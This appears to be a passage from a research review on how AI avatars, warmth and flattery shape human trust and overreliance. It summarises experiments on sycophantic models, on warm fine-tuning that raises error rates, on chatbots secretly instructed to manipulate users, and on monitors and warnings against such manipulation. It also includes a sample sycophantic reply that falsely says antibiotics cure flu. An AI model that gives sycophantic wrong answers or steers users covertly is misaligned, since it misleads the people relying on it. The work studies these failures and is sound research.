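*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a talking avatar makes a chatbot better at persuading people to choose products with less packaging. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke for at least five minutes with an animated character: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

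Before and after the conversations, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). One product in each pair had less packaging. Even people who had no conversation chose 0.57 more of the products with less packaging the second time, perhaps because they had guessed the task's purpose. The table shows how much further each conversation shifted people's choices, after adjusting for their first choices and personal characteristics, and how trustworthy they rated their partner on a scale from 1 to 7.

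| Conversation partner | Extra low-packaging choices, out of four | Rated trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg avatar | 0.61 | 4.71 |
| Beluga whale avatar | 0.49 | 5.25 |
| Emma Watson avatar | 0.48 | 4.99 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | 0.40 | 4.62 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | 4.57 |

All four avatars changed people's choices more than the text chatbot did, and no avatar reliably beat another. The effect did not seem to come from greater trust. People found the avatar of an unnamed woman about as trustworthy as the text chatbot, yet only the avatar changed their choices. Greta Thunberg's avatar changed them most, despite a middling trust rating. The avatars had no detectable effect on how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause or on their willingness to share climate information.

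The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, which had similar personas, instructions and facts. But the woman had a visible face and a synthetic voice, and participants talked to her instead of typing. Any of these could explain the difference in results. Someone who says aloud that she will buy refills may feel more committed to buying them than someone who types the same words, whatever the avatar looks like. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need at least one group that talked to a voice without a face.

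The text chatbot's lack of any effect is also odd, given how much typed conversations have changed political attitudes in other experiments. This may be because all the chatbots were told to give figures only when asked, apart from one comparison about refills that they could mention, and typed persuasion seems to work through facts. The avatars may therefore have beaten an unusually weak text chatbot. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also cite an earlier project, Future You, in which text, voice and avatar versions had similar main effects.

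About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation, by 0.66 out of four. Some of them had repeated the conversation in between, and the whale's lead over the other avatars could have been due to chance. The products were only pictures on a screen. The advice was reasonable, so choosing products with less packaging is hardly a sign of misplaced trust.

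Hamada and Gu have built a program, Deskmate, that could help researchers separate the effect of a chatbot's face from that of its voice. It picks up the sound of an ordinary voice chatbot and moves an avatar's mouth in time with it. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same chatbot with no avatar, a still one or a moving one. People might talk differently to a face, though, and so get different answers. To measure the effect of the face alone, Hamada and Gu suggest playing everyone the same recorded speech. They have not yet tested whether the avatar changes how people respond.

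### Robots

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) gives striking evidence of misplaced trust in a physical robot. Robinette, Li and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead each volunteer to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

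Robinette and colleagues then tried more obvious failures with smaller groups. Even when the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. In the group's earlier computer simulations, by contrast, people tended to stop following a robot after it made a mistake. Smoke and a real alarm may leave people less time to think. They may also make a robot seem like part of the building's safety equipment, and so presumably programmed for a fire.

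The experiment shows that people can follow a robot shortly after seeing it fail, but it doesn't show that they followed it because it had a body. They might have followed a lit arrow on the wall just as readily. They may also have assumed that a university would not put volunteers in real danger, which would have made it reasonable to follow the robot and see what happened.

Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a body in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011). Their participants worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or shown on live video. People were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw books away when the robot was in the room. Physical presence can therefore increase compliance, but people may comply with an odd request out of politeness or curiosity, so complying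 is not quite the same as believing bad advice.

### The uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. A figure that looks almost human can seem eerie, and people's liking for it drops sharply, recovering only if the figure becomes indistinguishable from a person. This dip in a graph of liking against human likeness is called the uncanny valley.

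The uncanny valley could limit how far designers can exaggerate a social cue. Eyes twice the normal size would look disturbing on a realistic human face, because viewers compare it with the faces they know. But a cartoon character can have enormous eyes without looking disturbing. A designer could avoid the valley by making a character less realistic, and still exaggerate the features that people find appealing. Dolls and cartoon animals that fit Lorenz's baby schema are already made this way.

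Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave their avatars an animated look and soft, rounded features partly for this reason. Their results are compatible with the idea, since the whale did about as well as the human characters. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone found the avatars eerie, or compare them with realistic versions. The whale's story may also have mattered more than its appearance, since it talked about its home and family in the Arctic, and 22 of the 97 people who met it mentioned the animals or their point of view afterwards.

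People can also become fond of machines that look nothing like a person. Hamada and Gu report that Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since 2015 for AIBO robot dogs that nobody could repair, and that one head priest has held services for nearly 900 of the robots. Many owners may have lived with their robots for years, so these services are better evidence of attachment over time than of the appeal of a particular design.

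The uncanny valley concerns figures that fall short of looking human, so it is not a general limit on supernormal social stimuli, which go beyond what a human can offer. Kramer and colleagues note that synthetic photographs have already crossed it, and a supernormal cue such as unlimited patience has no obvious equivalent of a badly drawn eye. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot better than a strongly relationship-seeking one, but this only loosely resembles the uncanny valley because the chatbot had no face or voice. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, the generic voices sounded less human than real ones but slightly more trustworthy, whereas a simple version of the valley would predict less trust.

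### Testing for overtrust

To show that a cue causes overtrust, an experiment has to give people wrong advice with and without the cue and compare how often they act on it. The robot in the smoke is the only one of these cases in which people acted on guidance they had good reason to doubt, but the researchers did not vary the robot's body. The link between synthetic faces or voices and overtrust is inferred from ratings. The evidence on talking avatars shows a change in simulated shopping choices, but the advice was not wrong.

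A better experiment could give people a series of questions with advice from the same model, some of it correct and some of it wrong. One group would read the advice, another would hear it, and a third would hear it from an avatar, all with the same wording. If the avatar increased how often people followed correct and wrong advice by the same amount, they would be more compliant but no worse at telling the two apart. Their answers could even improve if most of the advice were correct. If the avatar increased their acceptance of wrong advice more than of correct advice, it would also have weakened their judgement.

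## Warm manner, accuracy and misplaced reliance

Experiments on a chatbot's warmth come closer to testing for overtrust, because one of them gave people wrong answers in either a friendly or a neutral tone. Warmth here means a manner that leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. It is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which is a matter of what an answer contains and not how it sounds. Suppose a man writes that he has had a miserable week with flu, that his daughter's wedding is on Saturday, and that he thinks antibiotics will cure him in time. A chatbot could answer him in any of these ways:

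| Manner and content | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral and correct | No. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics work only against bacteria. |
| Warm and correct | I'm so sorry, what awful timing with the wedding so close. Antibiotics won't help, I'm afraid, because a virus causes flu and they work only against bacteria. |
| Warm and wrong | I'm so sorry, what awful timing with the wedding so close. You're right, a course of antibiotics should have you back on your feet by Saturday. |

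The two correct replies contain the same facts. The wrong reply is sycophantic because it gives up accuracy to agree with him. A curt "Yes, that should work" would be just as sycophantic, even though it isn't warm.

Tests of AI models don't always distinguish warmth from sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that treat any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as suspect, which could push developers towards models that are accurate but cold. Their own test scores sycophancy separately from how appropriately the model responds to what the user has shared. A simulated user sends five messages, pressing repeatedly for a particular answer. The eight models they tested tended to give in, and when told to put accuracy first they became cold and dismissive. Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so their results are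 better evidence of how models fail than of how often they do.

### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations shared online, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They told GPT-4o to write messages that might come from "someone's closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings but no emojis and little extra length. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints these instructions.

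Ibrahim and colleagues then further trained five models (GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 8B and Llama 70B) on the rewritten conversations. They compared each warm model with its original version on four question sets. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the question set.

| Test | Average rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
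| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened when users revealed something about themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, or mentioned what was at stake. When the user sounded sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference to the gap, which narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was admiring or deferential.

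False beliefs had a similar effect to sadness. When users included a wrong guess, both the warm and the original models made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. When users expressed an emotion as well as a wrong guess, as the man with flu did, the gap was 12.1 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained to imitate the kindness may also learn the evasions. People who rate answers may also reward warmth over correctness, though *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the signals in such ratings are mixed and largely appropriate.

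Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the kind of question. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

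The warm models gave slightly shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing the original models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently. When the question contained a false belief, the instruction raised the error rate by up to 14 points for Qwen and up to 12 for the larger Llama.

### Whether better training removes the cost

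The cold models are an imperfect comparison, because their training replies were concise and direct as well as unemotional, and directness might itself improve accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by training three models on 15,870 shared conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three models on tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

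| Test | Before training | After training, original tone | After training, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Medical knowledge | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 |

The models lost accuracy on these tests whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the difference between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

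This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which similar training barely harmed. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were about as small as Llama 8B, the only model that lost general knowledge in the earlier experiments. Both differences could have made the training itself more damaging, which would make any separate effect of warmth harder to detect.

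Shi and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses. They built two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm with users who pushed a false view, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses on factual questions disappeared, even with the uniformly warm version. But the examples came from the training portions of the same collections as many of the test questions, so practice on similar questions may have hidden some of the harm.

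One loss remained, on an honesty test of whether models under pressure contradicted beliefs they had stated elsewhere. Training on uniformly warm replies lowered the three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. When the tone was matched to the task, all three scored higher than their uniformly warm versions, but two still scored below where they had started. Since the two versions used the same questions, this is some evidence that uniform warmth does do some harm, despite the paper's title.

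Sycophancy was also hard to reduce. On a test that made models choose whether to agree with the user, Llama 8B chose not to in 3.7% of cases before training and 9.6% after training with matched tones. This was the largest improvement Shi and colleagues achieved.

The harm from warmth also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 fairly small models agreeable and disagreeable personalities. The agreeable personalities were markedly more sycophantic in some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference was much smaller in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. So the trade-off between warmth and accuracy isn't fixed, and careful training can reduce it. But a September 2026 review by Pulipaka and colleagues found no established way to train sycophancy out of a model. The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and large developers may handle warmth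 better than this simple kind of training does, though small companies that build companion apps on freely available models may well not.

### Warm wrong answers

A less accurate model does more harm if its manner also leads people to accept its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions that online sources tend to answer misleadingly, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question. Three answers were right and three were wrong, but participants didn't know this. They could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

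Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and a cheerful offer of more help at the end. When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (a rise of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). For example, someone with a 30% chance of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 47% chance of choosing it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect on the odds could range from a slight increase to almost a fourfold one.

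The warm chatbot seemed to increase overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. But it also seemed to increase agreement when it was right, by almost as much (0.66, p = 0.057). The first result narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance and the second narrowly missed it, so they don't show that warmth increases agreement only with wrong answers. Warmth may have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

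The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth did not detectably change how much people checked, either. Checking was largely a personal habit, with 82 people opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opening any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict a correct answer, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites disagree. When participants explained how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

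### When warmth made an assistant less persuasive

A second experiment by the same team had a different result. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK about a flood barrier for a fictional city. Participants read that experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks, then approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

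The four versions of the assistant were either warm or neutral, and either did or didn't explain their points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Warmth again consisted of greetings, praise and emojis. Without the personal explanations, the warm assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one did (β = −0.150, p = 0.031). The warm assistant with personal explanations reduced confidence about as much as the neutral one without them.

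Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. The assistant's warmth had no detectable effect on the final decision, with an estimate close to zero (β = −0.042, p = 0.607).

The results of the two experiments can both be right because participants had different tasks. In the quiz, people wanted a fact and often found conflicting sources, so a friendly manner may have been enough to persuade an uncertain person to accept the chatbot's answer. The flood-barrier assistant was trying to talk people out of an expert recommendation, so its praise and emojis could have seemed incompetent or manipulative. Yazan and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test either. They also point out that participants had no personal stake in the fictional city and so may not have felt uncertain enough for warmth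 to matter.

A shift in confidence also may not change a decision. Someone might reject the budget whether their confidence in the experts falls from 80 to 60 or only to 67.

Chance is another possible explanation. The effects of warmth on wrong answers in the quiz and on persuasion in the flood-barrier experiment only just reached statistical significance. The effect on persuasion was no longer significant after adjusting for the length and readability of the answers, which differed between versions. Both experiments also used a rather crude kind of warmth, such as "Amazing question!", and people may respond quite differently to the attentive sympathy that the man with flu received.

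### Knowing about AI and relying on it

Participants in both experiments rated how familiar they were with a list of AI terms. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who reported more familiarity trusted the assistant's competence less (β = −0.137, p = 0.036). Yet they relied on it more, in that they were more likely to end up rejecting the experts' budget, as the assistant's arguments recommended (β = 0.176, p = 0.008).

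The clerk who sends out machine translations does the same, but her employer gives her no choice, whereas these participants were free to ignore the assistant. People who know AI well might have judged its arguments on their merits and found them good enough. Or they might have overestimated their ability to judge them, which is one of the explanations Yazan and colleagues offer. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI, so the measure may capture confidence as much as knowledge.

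In the quiz, people who reported more familiarity with AI did better when the chatbot was wrong. The flood-barrier experiment had no right answer, so following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. These results don't show that knowing about AI makes people rely on it too much.

### Competence and warmth

Trust seems to depend more on how competent a chatbot appears than on how warm it is. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6.

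The comparison is reasonably fair because participants noticed the two changes about equally. Between the extremes, their ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points and their ratings of its competence by 3.0. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels, so friendliness beyond an ordinary level added almost no trust. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no detectable effect on them.

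Kadambi and colleagues take this to mean that trust comes less from friendliness than from coherence, the impression that a system reasons consistently and knows what it is talking about. That is mildly reassuring, since competence is a better reason for trust than charm, but participants were rating only how competent the system seemed. The warm, wrong reply about antibiotics is coherent, and someone who didn't know that a virus causes flu would have no reason to think it incompetent.

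### Flattering advice

Flattery has clearer effects than friendliness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that Gu and colleagues cite, in which eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

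Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement rather than criticism | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
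|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

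People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Each participant tried only one kind of model, so these are differences between groups, and no one directly chose flattery over criticism.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that told them so would have been giving good advice. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm, since outsiders had already agreed that the person in each dilemma was at fault.

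One of the experiments varied the manner of the replies separately from their content. Making replies warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Endorsement had a large effect in either style, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound more like a machine would probably do little good. Labelling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its effect either, although people said they trusted it less than one labelled as human-written.

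### What this means for the argument

The argument's fourth premise, that stronger social cues do not indicate greater accuracy, holds up well for warmth. GPT-4o became warmer and less accurate in the same round of training. Even if Shi and colleagues are right that the training caused the drop in accuracy, rather than the warm tone, the result still supports the premise because the warmer model was no more accurate.

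The evidence only partly supports the third premise, that people's response to the cues includes trust and reliance. Friendliness slightly increases trust. It also increased agreement with wrong answers in one experiment, but had no detectable effect on decisions in another. The evidence is stronger for praise and agreement, because people trusted a model more when it took their side, and they acted on its judgement of them.

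Warmth could lead people to accept more errors even if it had no effect on reliance. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept half of the wrong ones, which gives them 10 false beliefs. If warmth adds 7.4 errors and users still accept half, they end up with about 14 false beliefs. If warmth also doubles the odds that they accept a wrong answer, as it seemed to in the quiz, they end up with about 18.

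## Matching trust to reliability, and where it fails

Users accept more of a chatbot's errors when they trust it more than its reliability warrants. Engineers were studying mismatches between trust and reliability in ships, aircraft and factories long before chatbots became common. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

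Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Trust has good resolution if it separates better systems from worse ones. It has poor resolution if, for example, someone trusts a chatbot that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust a chatbot to correct her grammar but not to work out a drug dose, and might trust it less after a bad update. If her trust is about right on average but not specific, she will still accept many errors, because she trusts weak answers as much as strong ones.

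### Discernment and readiness to accept

Researchers can observe reliance more easily than trust, so they usually measure two kinds of mistake:

overreliance = P(accept | the answer is wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | the answer is right)

People can agree with an AI without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a user had already chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. In stricter experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then look at what they do when the AI disagrees.

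Neither rate is enough alone, since a person who rejects everything has no overreliance at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates that ability from a general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Let H be the share of right answers a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then:

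discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A person with a d′ of zero is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so he accepts 8 wrong answers. The developer then gives the model a friendlier manner, which makes the user readier to accept its answers but no better or worse at telling right from wrong, so his d′ stays the same. If he now accepts 96% of the right answers, he also accepts about 58.5% of the wrong ones. In the last column, the friendlier manner also lowers the model's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, the average loss that Ibrahim,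 Hafner and Rocher measured in their warm models.

| | Neutral manner | Friendlier manner | Friendlier and less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 80 | 80 | 72.6 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The friendlier manner alone slightly reduces the user's total mistakes, from 16 to about 15, because most of the answers are right and he now rejects fewer of them. Whether he is better off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If he is asking about films, he has probably gained a little. If he is asking which medicines he can safely combine, the 3.7 extra wrong answers he accepts could matter far more than the right answers he no longer rejects. So a readiness to accept advice is not a fault in itself, and a remedy that only reduces it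 can do harm.

Many people accept too little advice from AI. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets of more than 41,000 judgements about skin cancer, faked videos, hotel reviews and other subjects. When the AI contradicted someone's first judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicate poor discernment and a strong tendency to reject advice. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so rejecting its advice this often caused more errors than it prevented.

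The advice in these experiments was just a label or a probability, with no conversation around it, so the experiments are a useful baseline for advice without social cues. People were bad at telling good advice from bad even without those cues.

### Showing the system's uncertainty

The obvious way to improve discernment is to show people when the system is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw uncertainty estimates for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for individual words. The display shaded words a darker red for higher uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

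| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy or widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Shading individual words made people more likely to agree with the AI overall, much as the friendlier manner does in the invented example. Perhaps shading a few words red made the rest look safe.

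The display of reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty. They also became less confident in their own answers. Some may have felt that the display was a substitute for their own checking.

This study tests uncertainty displays as they exist, not what a good one could achieve. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's estimates unadjusted, and note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. A display can't help people spot errors if it shows low uncertainty beside them. Wording may matter too. The researchers describe earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

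None of the participants had an existing relationship with the chatbot. The same is true of the trials of labels and warnings below, so those trials don't show how these remedies work on people who are attached to a system.

### Labels and reminders

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the source was so obviously an AI that 29.5% of the people who had seen no label later remembered seeing one. Labels can fail even when the source is less obvious. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were not told who the author was. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points, with no significant difference between the groups. Knowing that a machine wrote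 something may affect the persuasiveness of a policy argument less than it affects the closeness that Kleinert and colleagues measured.

General disclaimers about accuracy can backfire. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), such disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in AI-generated information, and some readers took them as a sign of honesty. One respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. People familiar with AI products seemed to skip the warnings as routine text.

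The effect may be different when a companion itself mentions that it is an AI. In *CompanionSim* (2026), such statements made companion chatbots less likeable and lowered cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of competence. Because these findings are based on ratings, they show that people became warier but don't show whether they got better at recognising bad advice.

Some laws now require AI companions to remind users periodically that the companion is not human. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says she sees no clear evidence that these reminders prevent attachment. People who feel close to a chatbot generally already know it isn't human. She also thinks reminders could do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, so reminding them that it is a machine might encourage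 them to disclose more, and disclosure strengthens attachment. Others might be sad to be reminded that their only confidant isn't real.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companions, argues for more reminders. It suggests that people naturally attribute a mind to a fluent system, so one reminder at the start may not be enough, and companions may need to repeat it during emotionally charged exchanges. Campos-Castillo's concern about distress is also most serious during those exchanges. Neither side has a trial of reminders on attached users that could settle the matter. Such a trial would have to measure distress as well as reliance, because a reminder could reduce reliance but cause distress.

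### Warnings about manipulation

Warnings work better when they reveal what a system has been instructed to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their chatbot's persuasive effect by showing people its instructions, and the estimated effect fell on all 60 policy issues. People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the control group and argued back more. The experiment can't show whether they discounted the chatbot's false claims more than its true ones.

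Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings during the conversation. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. For about half the participants, a notice appeared after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a tactic such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and clicking a tag revealed the phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. Participants who got these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's view than the others.

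This is a large effect, but participants may not have become better at telling honest advice from manipulation. Every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so anyone who stopped believing it altogether would have done very well. Smith and colleagues would have needed a group whose chatbot gave honest advice to find out whether the warnings made people reject honest advice too.

The warnings were also more accurate than a real product's would probably be, because the software took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify tactics from the conversation alone, its answers hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

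Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a separate model to monitor the conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. For instance, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower ratings. When the monitor detected steering, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a short prompt to reflect. Compliance with the steered suggestions fell from 71.7% without the dog to 53.7% with it.

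Participants resisted manipulation more but didn't get noticeably better at pointing it out. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern (a manipulative design or tactic). Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and went along with the suggestion that followed 77% of the time. The barking may have worked as a simple cue to say no. The 18-point drop covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people also turned down more of the sound ones. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

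Warnings did much less to reduce the influence of flattery about people's own behaviour. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. The plain version, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on any measure. A second version warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that such agreement could harm their relationships and wellbeing.

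The two stronger banners reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people a little less likely to want to return. They did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the estimates are consistent with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. A good remedy should instead reduce the influence of bad advice without lowering trust.

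People who saw the banners also felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through those feelings, whereas warnings affect deliberate judgements about the chatbot. People's wishes may matter too. Hardly anyone wants to be secretly pushed into a bad investment, but someone who has quarrelled with her sister may be glad to hear that she was right, despite the banner. A banner that might apply to any reply also gives her no particular reason to doubt the one she received.

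### Slowing people down, and training them

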